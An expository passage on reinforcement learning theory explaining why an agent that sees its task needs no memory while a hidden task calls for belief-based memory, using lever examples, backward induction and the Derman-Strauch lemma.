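# Why an agent that can see which task it faces needs no memory or learning, and why a hidden task requires both

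## What is being claimed, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Typically, the agent practises one task, such as a video game, until it does it well. Researchers also train a single agent on many related tasks, giving it a different one each time, so that it can handle new tasks quickly. Whether such an agent can see which task it currently has strongly affects whether memory is of any use to it.

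The two-lever task shows the difference between a visible task and a hidden one. An agent gets ten pulls on two levers, one of which always pays 1 and the other always 0. A fair coin toss before the first pull decides which lever pays, and this stays fixed for all ten pulls. In the lit room, a lamp over the paying lever stays on throughout. The dark room has no lamp and looks the same on every pull, whichever lever pays. Only the agent in the dark room needs to remember anything.

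In the lit room, memory and learning seem to be of no use. The agent looks for the lamp and pulls the lever under it, and it would do just as well if someone wiped its memory after every pull. In the dark room, the agent has to try a lever, see whether it gives a reward, and use the result to choose its next pull. Without that result, the second pull would be no better informed than the first. This is easy to see with levers, but the general claim also covers tasks with many states, random outcomes and long-delayed rewards, so stating it requires some vocabulary.

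### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of a single task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. The model is named for the Markov property, the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier states would not improve a prediction. The agent also always knows which state it is in. The room where the left lever gives the reward is an MDP with one state, two actions, and a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The room where the right lever gives the reward is another MDP, with the rewards swapped.

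Whether the Markov property holds depends on what one puts into the state, and an agent doesn't have to remember anything the state already contains. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a racing game, where the state may include the car's speed and the time since the start as well as a picture of the track. The picture alone isn't enough, because where the car goes next depends on its speed, which a still picture doesn't show. An agent with only the picture would have to remember the previous one and compare the two.

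A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Often a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, making the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. For the levers $\gamma = 1$, so the return is the number of pulls on the lever that gives a reward. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

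When episodes have a fixed length, the best action can depend on the time as well as the state. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent on its last step will generally choose differently from one with many steps left. The simplest remedy is to include the time step in the state for such episodes. A policy that depends only on the state, defined this way, is a Markov policy.

### When the agent cannot see everything

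A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state. It gets an observation instead, and an observation function gives the probability of each possible observation. In the dark room, the state includes which lever gives the reward, but the agent gets the same observation on every pull.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot maps its latest observation straight to an action, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Adding some randomness helps somewhat, because the robot then sometimes does the right thing in each place, but to act well it has to use its memory of past actions and observations. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) calls policies without such memory "memoryless (or reactive)", and here "reactive"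 describes any rule that picks each action from the current observation alone. A Markov policy is reactive if the observation shows the whole state.

A history-dependent policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, can use the whole history $h_t$, which contains all the observations, actions and rewards of the episode so far. It need not use all of it, so every reactive policy is also a history-dependent policy. The best history-dependent policy therefore has an expected return at least as high as that of the best reactive policy. The difference between the two returns is the gain from memory, and the question is when that gain is zero.

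Whether an agent needs memory depends partly on what counts as the current observation. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) includes the previous action and reward in it. An agent in the dark room could then manage with a reactive rule (repeat the last pull if it produced a payout, switch if it didn't), because the observation would contain everything the rule uses. In the two-lever task here, a payout goes into the history but does not appear in the next observation.

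### Many tasks and one agent

Describing many tasks at once requires a family of MDPs. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual MDP as a tuple $(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{M})$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of contexts, $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the shared states and actions, and $\mathcal{M}$ assigns to each context $c$ an MDP with its own transitions, rewards and starting distribution. The context stays the same for the whole episode. The paper's motivating example is a website whose visitors differ in traits such as age, gender and location. The context is visible if the site has the visitor's profile; otherwise it has to be inferred from the visitor's clicks. In the lever example, $c$ is either "left pays" or "right pays". From here on, "task" means the rewards and dynamics of one episode, and $c$ is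 the task's identity.

Hallak and colleagues deliberately leave open how the environment picks $c$, and even allow an adversary to pick it. But "the highest expected return across tasks" is undefined without probabilities, so the claim needs a distribution $p(c)$ from which the environment draws the task at the start. In the lever example, that distribution is the fair coin.

Tasks can differ in what an action does as well as in what it earns. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three states. In one context, an action leads to a state worth 10. In another, the same action leads to a different state, worth 1. In a third, it leads to the same state as in the first context, but that state is now worth 1. An agent that sees only its starting state cannot adjust its action to the context, so the paper gives the policy the context as a second input,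 $\pi(a \mid s, c)$. The pair $(s, c)$ is called the augmented state.

Hallak and colleagues advise against including $c$ in the state. Because $c$ never changes during an episode, this produces one large MDP made of disconnected pieces, and they think such a model generalizes worse than separate models would. That is a fair concern when the model must be estimated from data, but it doesn't affect the claim here, which is about the best policy for a given model.

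The literature uses "episode" in a second way. Beck and colleagues let the agent play several episodes of the same task in a row, keeping its memory between them, and call the whole series a trial. Here, "episode" refers to the whole series, so that one episode always corresponds to one task.

### Learning without changing the weights

"Learning" has two senses here. It usually means that a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights over thousands or millions of episodes. It can also mean that an agent changes its behaviour during an episode as it receives evidence about the task, while its weights stay fixed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues studied this second kind in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), using recurrent networks, which have a memory because they feed their own internal activity back in at every step. They froze the weights after training, but the network's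 activity still changed with each new input, so its choice of action could depend on the whole episode so far. *RL²* (2016), by Duan, Schulman and colleagues, similarly distinguishes a "slow" algorithm that sets the weights from a "fast" one whose working state is held in the network's activations.

The recent name for this is in-context reinforcement learning, the subject of *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where the weights $\theta$ are fixed and $C_t$ is the context, meaning the material the network is given, such as past actions and rewards. They add that the input must carry evidence the agent can use to adapt its later decisions to the task, so a policy that merely conditions on some input doesn't qualify.

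By that test, the agent in the lit room does not learn during the episode. Its choice depends on the lamp, but it behaves the same way on the tenth pull as on the first. An agent in the dark room that tries left, gets nothing and then pulls right nine times does learn. Training can put the rule "stay with a lever that gives a reward, leave one that doesn't" into its weights, but not which lever gives the reward in this episode, because the coin is tossed after training ends.

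### The claim

If the current observation always shows both the state and the task, then some policy that uses only that observation achieves as much expected reward as any other policy, including those that remember everything and learn as they go. If the observation shows the state but not the task, the best policy must in general depend on the history. All it needs from the history is a belief over tasks, $b_t(c) = \Pr(c \mid h_t)$, which is the probability of each task $c$ given the history $h_t$.

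Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$, averaged over tasks drawn from $p(c)$. With the task in view, $o_t = (s_t, c)$:

$$\max_{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)} J(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, c)} J(\pi)$$

With the task hidden, $o_t = s_t$:

$$\max_{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)} J(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, b_t)} J(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} J(\pi)$$

The equation for the visible task means that the agent gains nothing from memory. The proof treats $(s, c)$ as the state of a single MDP. For the hidden task, the equality means that the belief and the current state together are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything the agent needs to choose well. The policy that reaches the maximum is the Bayes-optimal policy. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) use the same setup in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, where the task is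 drawn once, held fixed and left out of the observation.

The sign on the right is "at least" rather than "more than", so the word "must" is justified only where the inequality is strict. If the same actions are best in every task, the agent loses nothing by not knowing which one it has. Duan and colleagues say that the agent has to act on its belief as long as different tasks require different strategies. That condition is nearly right but slightly too broad. If an episode in the dark room consisted of a single pull, the two tasks would still call for different levers, but memory would be worthless because the agent would get no evidence before its only decision. With ten pulls, the inequality is strict.

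Both statements are about the best performance any policy could achieve. A trained agent may perform much worse, or have a memory it doesn't need, without contradicting either statement.

### Three uses of memory

A "history-dependent" agent may only need to remember a fixed cue, or it may need to revise a belief as it gets evidence. A third room shows the difference. Suppose the lamp flashes over the lever that pays out before the first pull, then goes out for good. The agent has to remember whether that lever is on the left or the right, but it never has to update this, because it learns nothing new from the payouts. In the lit room, it doesn't have to remember anything. In the dark room, it starts at even odds and has to revise its belief using evidence it gets by pulling levers.

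Belief revision is usually harder than it is in the dark room, where payouts are certain, so the agent learns which lever pays from one pull and then only has to remember it. In one of the tasks that Wang and colleagues used, one lever pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. A payout from the left lever on the first pull raises the probability that left is the better lever from 0.5 to 0.75, and a miss on the next pull of that lever returns it to 0.5. The agent therefore has to keep updating this probability throughout the episode.

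Researchers mix these jobs up. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) criticize many papers for testing "long-term memory" only on families of tasks, without isolating whether any decision depends on recalling a past event. They call a task Markov exactly when no decision depends on anything before the current step, which fits the lit room well. They also distinguish declarative memory (facts, within one episode of one environment) from procedural memory (skills, carried across environments or episodes). But they separate the two by counting environments and episodes in training, which puts the flashing lamp and the dark room in the same category. What the memory has to hold, and whether new evidence can change it, matter more for the present question.

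### Why the question comes up

Interest in this subject goes back largely to the recurrent agents of 2016, which kept improving at new tasks after their weights were frozen. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such agents do better as their context grows, even on test tasks quite unlike the training tasks, and infers that some reinforcement learning process must be running inside the network. This possibility concerns AI safety researchers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers networks that themselves run an optimization algorithm, which it calls mesa-optimizers, and warns that safety properties of the training algorithm may not carry over to them. It would therefore be useful to know when training can produce a second learning process that nobody designed. A 2020 post on the forum LessWrong,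 *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, reports three conditions from the DeepMind researchers: the system has a memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and its inputs form a sequence of similar tasks. A recurrent network trained on the lit levers meets all three conditions, but it has nothing to learn during an episode because it can see which task it faces.

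## Why does seeing the task make a reactive policy optimal?

An agent that can see its task gains nothing from memory, because the whole family of tasks can be treated as a single MDP and memory cannot raise the return in an MDP. This second fact is a classical result from the 1960s with two quite different proofs. One finds the best policy by working back from the last step. The other converts any policy with memory into a policy without memory that has the same return.

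### One MDP made of many tasks

Suppose every observation is the pair $(s, c)$, the ordinary state together with the task's identity. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, write a family of tasks in just this way, as one MDP whose state has a part that stays constant throughout the episode and a part that may vary. Its transitions and rewards are

$$P\big((s',c') \mid (s,c),a\big) = \begin{cases} P_c(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } c' = c \\ 0 & \text{if } c' \neq c \end{cases} \qquad\quad r\big((s,c),a\big) = r_c(s,a)$$

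where $P_c$ and $r_c$ are the transition probabilities and rewards of task $c$. The environment picks the starting state by drawing $c$ from $p(c)$ and then $s$ from that task's own starting distribution.

This is an ordinary MDP. Within task $c$, the next $s$ depends only on the current $s$ and the action, and $c$ never changes, so the pair $(s, c)$ has the Markov property. The lit room has two augmented states, "left is rewarded" and "right is rewarded", and no action leads from one to the other.

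The uncertainty about the task has become uncertainty about where the episode starts. Before the coin toss nobody can say which lever will pay, but by the time the agent first acts, it has seen the outcome. (This needs $c$ in every observation, so the lamp that only flashes once doesn't qualify.)

The observation doesn't have to name the task, either, as long as the agent can use it to tell the tasks apart wherever they call for different actions. Benjamins and colleagues prove that two tasks share an optimal policy that ignores the context unless there is a "conflict state", where the optimal action differs between them. A picture of an icy road, for example, may be enough without a "low friction" label. Benjamins and colleagues don't think designers should rely on this, and including a label in every observation is the safer way to meet the condition.

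### Working back from the last step

For the rest, Ghosh and colleagues cite the classical result that in an MDP some deterministic Markov policy does at least as well as any history-dependent one. Going through the proof is still useful because it shows where each assumption is used.

Take an episode of $T$ steps, and let $V_t(s,c)$ be the most reward that an agent in state $s$ of task $c$ can still expect from step $t$ onwards. Nothing remains after the last step, so $V_{T+1} = 0$. For the earlier steps,

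$$Q_t(s,c,a) = r_c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_c(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s',c), \qquad V_t(s,c) = \max_a Q_t(s,c,a)$$

This is the Bellman equation. $Q_t(s,c,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

On the last step, only the immediate reward $r_c(s,a)$ remains, so the best action and the value $V_T$ depend only on $(s,c)$. One step earlier, the best action depends on the immediate reward and the average of $V_T$ over the possible next states. Both are determined by $(s,c)$ and the action, so the best action and the value again depend only on $(s,c)$. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so an optimal policy can choose each action from $s$, $c$ and $t$ alone.

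It remains to rule out that some policy with memory does better. Take any history-dependent policy $\pi$, and let $W_t(h_t)$ be the reward it can still expect after a history $h_t$ that ends in $(s,c)$. The claim is that $W_t(h_t) \leq V_t(s,c)$ for every such history. On the last step, $W_T(h_T)$ is an average of $r_c(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ might take, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it. If the claim holds at step $t+1$, then at step $t$

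$$\begin{aligned} W_t(h_t) &= \sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t)\Big[r_c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_c(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\Big] \\ &\leq \sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t)\, Q_t(s,c,a) \;\leq\; V_t(s,c) \end{aligned}$$

The first inequality replaces $W_{t+1}$ with $V_{t+1}$, and the second holds, again, because an average can't exceed the maximum. Both are equalities for the policy that always picks the best action, so that policy is optimal.

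In the middle expression, the history affects only the weights $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. An agent with memory can vary these weights with the history, but the values $Q_t(s,c,a)$ are the same for every history that ends in $(s,c)$, so it can't do better than to put all the weight on the action with the largest value. David Blackwell made this point in 1964, in an abstract that Celebratio Mathematica reprints. Someone observes $x$ and $y$, picks an action $a$, and receives an income that depends only on $y$ and $a$. Blackwell proved that if $x$ and $y$ come from a known distribution, letting the choice depend on $x$ is "pointless", and used this to obtain memoryless strategies for problems with finitely many stages. Here, $y$ is the current $(s,c)$ and $x$ is everything before it.

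The proof also shows that the policy is optimal in each task separately, as well as on average. Since $c$ never changes during an episode, the recursion for one task doesn't involve any other task or $p(c)$. Following the lamp would therefore still be optimal if the coin in the lit room came up "left" nine times out of ten. The policy can also be deterministic.

With one pull left, pulling the lit lever is worth 1 and pulling the other is worth 0, so $V_{10} = 1$ in both tasks. Working backward gives $V_t = 11 - t$, so the whole episode is worth 10. At every step, pulling the unlit lever is worth 1 less than pulling the lit one, because a wrong pull loses one payout and changes nothing else.

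### Turning a policy with memory into one without

The second proof starts from an arbitrary policy instead of looking for the best one. In *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) considered a system with finitely many states and decisions, where the rule for making decisions may randomize and depend on the entire past. They proved that for any such rule and a given starting state, there is a memoryless rule that produces each state-decision pair with the same probability at each time. A memoryless rule, in their sense, depends only on the time and the current state.

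The construction is simple. Given a policy $\pi$ with memory, define a new policy by

$$\pi'_t(a \mid s,c) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(a_t = a \mid s_t = s,\, c)$$

Across all the episodes in which the original agent is in state $s$ of task $c$ at step $t$, it takes each action with some frequency. The new agent chooses its action there at random, with those same frequencies.

The proof goes forwards in time. Both agents start from the same distribution over states and tasks, and on the first step they take each action equally often in each state. Suppose the probabilities of all state-action pairs match at step $t$. The probability of being in $s'$ at the next step is

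$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s',\, c) = \sum_{s,a} \Pr(s_t = s,\, c,\, a_t = a)\, P_c(s' \mid s,a)$$

and everything on the right is the same for both agents, so the left side is too. The new agent then takes each action in each state as often as the original does, by construction, so the pairs match at step $t+1$ as well. (Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, gives the same argument in textbook notation.)

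The expected return depends on nothing else:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{s,c,a} r_c(s,a)\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, c,\, a_t = a)$$

Every probability in this sum is the same under both policies, so $J(\pi') = J(\pi)$. The same argument applies to any policy with memory, so no policy with memory can earn more than the best policy without it.

An agent in the lit room could ignore the lamp, try the left lever, and from then on pull whichever lever pays. The construction turns it into an agent that pulls left on the first step and follows the lamp on the other nine. Both earn 10 if left pays and 9 if right pays. The second agent learns nothing during the episode, because the lamp shows it what the first agent had to find out by pulling a lever.

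This result is now a standard tool. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) calls it the Derman-Strauch Lemma, and Puterman's textbook on MDPs has it as Theorem 5.5.1. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) applies it to an algorithm that advises a person who only sometimes follows the advice, and proves that the algorithm gains nothing by basing its advice on the whole history. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) extends it to agents whose actions can depend only on what happened at least a fixed number of steps earlier. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) includes policies that an algorithm updates online among the non-Markovian policies it covers. An agent that runs a learning algorithm during the episode therefore counts here as a history-dependent policy, however sophisticated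 the algorithm.

The match covers how often each state-action pair occurs at each step, but not how the steps within an episode depend on one another. For example, an agent in the lit room could ignore the lamp, toss a coin to choose a lever, and pull that lever ten times. Its memoryless counterpart would toss a coin before every pull. Both have an expected return of 5, but the first agent earns either 10 or 0 with equal probability, while the second usually earns about 5 and gets all ten payouts in only one of 1,024 episodes on average.

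The counterpart also depends on how episodes start, which *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, calls crucial. Suppose a robot enters a lobby by the north or south door, then turns left if it came from the north and right if it came from the south. If every episode starts at the north door, its memoryless counterpart always turns left. If half start at each door, the counterpart turns left or right with equal probability. No single memoryless policy reproduces the robot's behaviour from both doors. This doesn't affect the claim here, because the starting distribution is part of the problem, and the optimal policy from the backward recursion is best from every starting state anyway.

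Backward induction already proves the claim, but Derman and Strauch wanted the second proof for problems with constraints, where the constraints may forbid the highest-scoring rule. Feinberg and Shwartz explain in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* that classical dynamic programming needs a single suitable objective and usually can't solve such problems directly. Suppose pulling the left lever gives a reward but wears out the machine, and the owner allows at most 4.5 left pulls per episode on average. A fixed schedule can contain four left pulls but not four and a half, so the best policy has to randomize, for instance by pulling left with probability 0.45 each time. It still doesn't need memory, because the average number of left pulls is a sum over the same probabilities as the return. The memoryless counterpart of any permitted policy is therefore also permitted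 and has the same return.

### What experimenting costs

None of this means that an optimal agent must be reactive. Some reactive policy is optimal, but other optimal policies may use memory. The recursion makes it possible to say exactly which ones. Rearranging the definition of $Q_t$, the reward at each step equals $Q_t(s_t,c,a_t)$ minus the expected value of $V_{t+1}$ at the next state. Adding this up over the episode, most of the $V$ terms cancel, which leaves

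$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V_t(s_t,c) - Q_t(s_t,c,a_t)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy from the recursion and $\pi$ is any policy, with memory or without. Each term is the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best available one, and it can't be negative. So a policy loses reward only through the inferior actions it takes, and what it stores or computes on the side costs nothing. In the lit room, each pull of the unlit lever costs 1.

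| Rule in the lit room | Return if left pays | Return if right pays | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lit lever | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pull the lit lever and record every result | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignore the lamp, try left, then stay with the lever that pays | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Pull the lit lever, but test the other one once | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The maximum total reward is ten, since no pull gives more than 1. The agent that keeps records also earns ten as long as it keeps pulling the lit lever, even if it uses the records to form an accurate belief about which lever gives the reward. The agent that ignores the lamp makes half a wrong pull per episode on average. The agent that runs a single test does worse, because the test always reduces its reward and the lamp already shows which lever to pull.

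Memory can influence an optimal agent's actions when several actions are tied for best. *The Fundamental Theorem* points out that such ties can be extremely common, since adding an exact copy of an action to every state is enough to create them. If the room had two lit levers that both paid 1, an agent could use its memory to alternate between them and still earn 10.

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. The models sometimes abandon an attempt, go back and try something else, and the paper asks when training should favour this. It argues that if the MDP is known with certainty, an optimal policy doesn't need wrong attempts that serve only to enrich the history. When rewards are discounted or the horizon is finite, the paper ranks policies that backtrack below those that don't, because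 a wrong step takes extra text to correct and so is worth no more than the right one. But "no more" allows ties. If ten pulls earned a single prize for having pulled the paying lever at least once, a wrong first pull wouldn't lower the return. The paper does allow for ties when the horizon is infinite and nothing is discounted, since the model can then take as long as it needs to correct itself. In either case, a wrong attempt doesn't raise the return when the agent can already see which problem it has.

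### The assumptions

This result requires the goal to be maximizing expected total reward. A reactive policy can fall short under other reasonable goals, such as maximizing the chance of reaching a target. Suppose an agent has three pulls and gets a prize if the payouts add up to at least 4. The left lever always pays 1, the right lever pays 2 or 0 with equal chances, and all these rules are posted on a sign the agent can see. Both levers pay 1 on average, so every policy has an expected total of 3. But an agent that remembers its winnings can start with the right lever and, if it pays, pull the left lever twice to reach 4. If it doesn't pay, the agent needs the right lever to pay twice in a row, which happens a quarter of the time. Its chance of the prize is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4} = \frac{5}{8}$. An agent that sees only the sign and the number of the pull can't do better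 than $\frac{1}{2}$, which it gets from three right pulls or from one right and two left. Randomizing doesn't help, since it only averages over such schedules. If the state includes the running total and the prize counts as a reward at the end, a reactive policy also achieves $\frac{5}{8}$.

Rewards and transitions must not depend on anything before the current state and action. The proof relied on this when it used the same $Q_t$ after every history. Suppose the lit lever pays 1 half the time, and each time it pays, the other lever pays 2 on the next pull. With two pulls, the best plan is to pull the lit lever, then switch if it pays and stay if it doesn't, which earns 1.75 on average. If the observation shows only the lamp, the agent has to remember whether the first pull paid. Without memory, the best it can do is switch every time, which earns 1.5. *On Continuous Dynamic Programming*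 treats a model in which factors from all the earlier periods multiply each period's reward, much as compound interest would, and notes that this isn't a Markovian decision model in the usual sense. Either process becomes an MDP again if the state includes the missing information, which is the running product of the factors in the paper's model and whether the last pull paid in the lever example. But if the agent's observation leaves that information out, the agent needs memory even though it can see which task it faces.

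When episodes have a fixed length, the time step has to count as part of the state, as a small variation on the levers shows. Suppose the lit lever normally pays 1, but the agent can instead use a turn to wind a spring, which pays nothing and raises the next payout to 3. The agent can see whether the spring is wound. With three turns, it should wind, collect 3, and then pull for 1, for a total of 4, since winding on the last turn would be a waste. An agent that can't tell which turn it is has to treat the unwound spring the same way on the first turn and the last. It earns 3 if it always winds or never does, and at most about 3.4 if it randomizes. Memory would help this agent only by letting it count turns. With a discount factor and no fixed end, the future from a given state is the same at every step, so the agent doesn't need to count. The version of the matching argument in *The Fundamental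 Theorem* then produces a policy that ignores both the time and the history.

Finite sets of states, actions and tasks keep the proof simple, because a finite set of numbers always has a largest member. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. If action number $n$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/n$, every action is worse than the next, so no policy is optimal, with or without memory. We can then claim only that reactive policies get arbitrarily close to the highest return that any policy can approach.

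Infinite sets are common here, since the task may be a continuous quantity such as friction or the length of a pole. In the benchmark library that Benjamins and colleagues built, 91% of the 145 context features are continuous. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, works out what the backward recursion then requires. Roughly, the value function and the rule that picks the best action must both be measurable, which means regular enough to have an average. Light shows how a natural choice of definitions can fail, using an example where states and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 if the pair falls in a certain set and 0 otherwise. The set is measurable, but the collection of states from which some action lands in it is not. The value function is 1 on that collection and 0 elsewhere, so it isn't measurable either. A broader notion of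 measurability fixes this case, and continuous rewards and transitions with a suitably closed and bounded set of actions avoid it. The matching argument has a similar problem, because it divides the original policy's behaviour into conditional probabilities that may not exist in very general spaces. Feinberg and Shwartz report that this can't happen with countably many states, that it can be resolved for the usual continuous spaces, and that they know of no application that needs anything larger. This assumption therefore seems safe in practice.

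The last assumption is that the agent can carry out the optimal policy. Both proofs allow any function from $(s,c)$ and the time step to actions, whereas a real agent is a network of a particular size and design. If the designer of an agent for the lit room leaves the lamp out of the network's input, every reactive policy the network can represent earns 5 on average, even though the lamp is on. With memory, the agent could try a lever and earn 9.5. A network may also receive $c$ but be unable to work out the right action in the time available for one step, or training may have left it with a poor policy for that task. In either case, an optimal reactive policy exists but the agent isn't following it, so the proofs don't rule out that memory would help.

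## Is it enough to see the task once, at the start?

Both proofs relied on the agent seeing the task's identity at every step, but often an agent sees it only once. If the lamp is on for the first pull only, an agent that remembers which lever was lit still earns 10. An agent without memory gets the first pull right, but on the other nine it can't tell which lever gives the reward, because the room looks the same either way. Its expected total is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, which is 4.5 less than with memory.

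More generally, write $o_0$ for the observation behind the agent's first action, and suppose that $o_0$ reveals $c$ while every later observation shows only the state. An agent that keeps $o_0$ can look up $c$ whenever it needs to and follow the optimal policy for a visible task, so

$$\max_{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)} J(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, o_0)} J(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi(a_t \mid o_t)} J(\pi)$$

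The optimal policy depends only on the current state $s$, which again includes the time step, and the first observation $o_0$. The current observation alone generally isn't enough to determine the policy's action, because it no longer contains $c$ after the first step.

### A sign at the entrance

The standard example is the T-maze that Bakker (2001) used to test recurrent networks in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*. The agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where it has to turn north or south to reach a goal it can't see. A "road sign" at the start shows which way to turn. The agent observes 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the sign, then 101 throughout the corridor and 010 at the junction. The reward is 4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong one. Because the junction looks the same in both tasks, an agent without memory can only guess there, for an average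 reward of 1.95.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes two versions of this maze, which differ only in whether the sign's two digits stay visible after the first cell. If they do, a reactive policy is optimal again.

As with the lamp that goes out, the agent needs storage but no learning. It stores one bit at the entrance and keeps it unchanged until the end of the corridor.

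Training an agent to store even one bit can be hard. Bakker compared three systems on the maze, which required exactly one bit of memory. The worst was a table-based agent with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off. The best was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what it stores and when it forgets. It succeeded in all ten runs with corridors of up to 50 steps. Bakker's explanation is that the table-based agent, unlike the networks, doesn't calculate how its performance depends on past events, so it gets little indication that setting the bit at the entrance was useful.

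Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, trained agents on a similar maze where a correct final turn earns a reward of 1. Agents built on transformers, which have access to a whole sequence of inputs at once, solved it even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps and did worse than the 0.5 that the best memoryless policy earns. A simpler approach is to give the agent a window of its most recent observations, but the window has to reach back to the sign. In *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025), the window had to be as long as the corridor to make the maze solvable.

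The agent doesn't always need to remember everything it sees at the start. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, work out the least memory a network needs to reproduce an expert's behaviour. In one of their tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, then waits. It needs two bits of memory while it waits, one after the grasp and none after the placement. If the slot is shown again before the placement, the robot doesn't have to remember it in the meantime. In another task, an early probe reveals which of up to 512 masses an object has. The mass affects how the arm moves but never what the expert does, so the robot doesn't need to remember it, and the trained networks kept almost no memory of it.

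### Telling storage from learning

You can't tell what memory is used for from the size of the gain it brings. In the dark room, the best reactive policy earns 5 and trying a lever first earns 9.5, which is again a gain of 4.5. Two agents can even behave identically while using memory differently. If the lamp is on for the first pull only, one agent might store the lamp's position, while another follows the lamp once and then stays with whichever lever pays. Both earn 10. Hiding the payouts until the episode is over would distinguish them, because the first agent would still earn 10 but the second would no longer know whether to stay.

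Bakker's other experiment has this ambiguity. An agent balances a pole on a cart with two actions, one pushing left and the other right, and the directions are swapped in a second mode. An input shows the mode only for the first second. In two of ten runs, the LSTM learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both modes, and in the other eight it managed hundreds or thousands of steps. Bakker concludes that it remembered the mode, which is plausible, but a network with memory could also rediscover the mode by pushing the cart and seeing which way it moves. The simpler recurrent network used for comparison evidently did neither, because it learned to balance the pole only while the mode was shown.

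### When is the first observation sufficient?

The first observation is sufficient if nothing that happens later can change the probability of any task:

$$\Pr(c \mid h_t) = \Pr(c \mid o_0) \quad \text{for every reachable history } h_t$$

A history is reachable if some policy has a positive chance of producing it. Here $h_t$ contains only what the agent has observed, so it leaves out any payouts still hidden.

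Under this condition, the agent can do without the rest of the history. The probability of the next state is

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid h_t, a) = \sum_c \Pr(c \mid o_0)\, P_c(s' \mid s_t, a)$$

and the expected reward is the same kind of average, $\sum_c \Pr(c \mid o_0)\, r_c(s_t, a)$. On the right-hand side, the history matters only through $s_t$ and $o_0$. The pair $(s, o_0)$ is therefore the state of an ordinary MDP, and the earlier result for MDPs says that some policy based on this pair is optimal.

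If $o_0$ identifies the task, the condition holds automatically, because later evidence can't change a probability of 0 or 1. But the condition can also hold when $o_0$ doesn't identify the task. Suppose the room is dark and the agent finds out its payouts only after the tenth pull. During the episode its history contains only its own choices, so the probability that left pays stays at one half. The first observation is sufficient even though it gives no information about the task, and every policy earns 5 on average. Neither memory nor any learning algorithm can help, because there is nothing to learn during the episode.

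If the first observation is sufficient, an agent can always do without learning, but it may also have no use for learning when this condition fails. Suppose the lamp always marks the better lever, but that lever pays 1 in some rooms and 2 in others. The agent can infer from the first payout which kind of room it is in, so the probabilities change, but it should keep pulling the same lever.

### A lamp that is sometimes wrong

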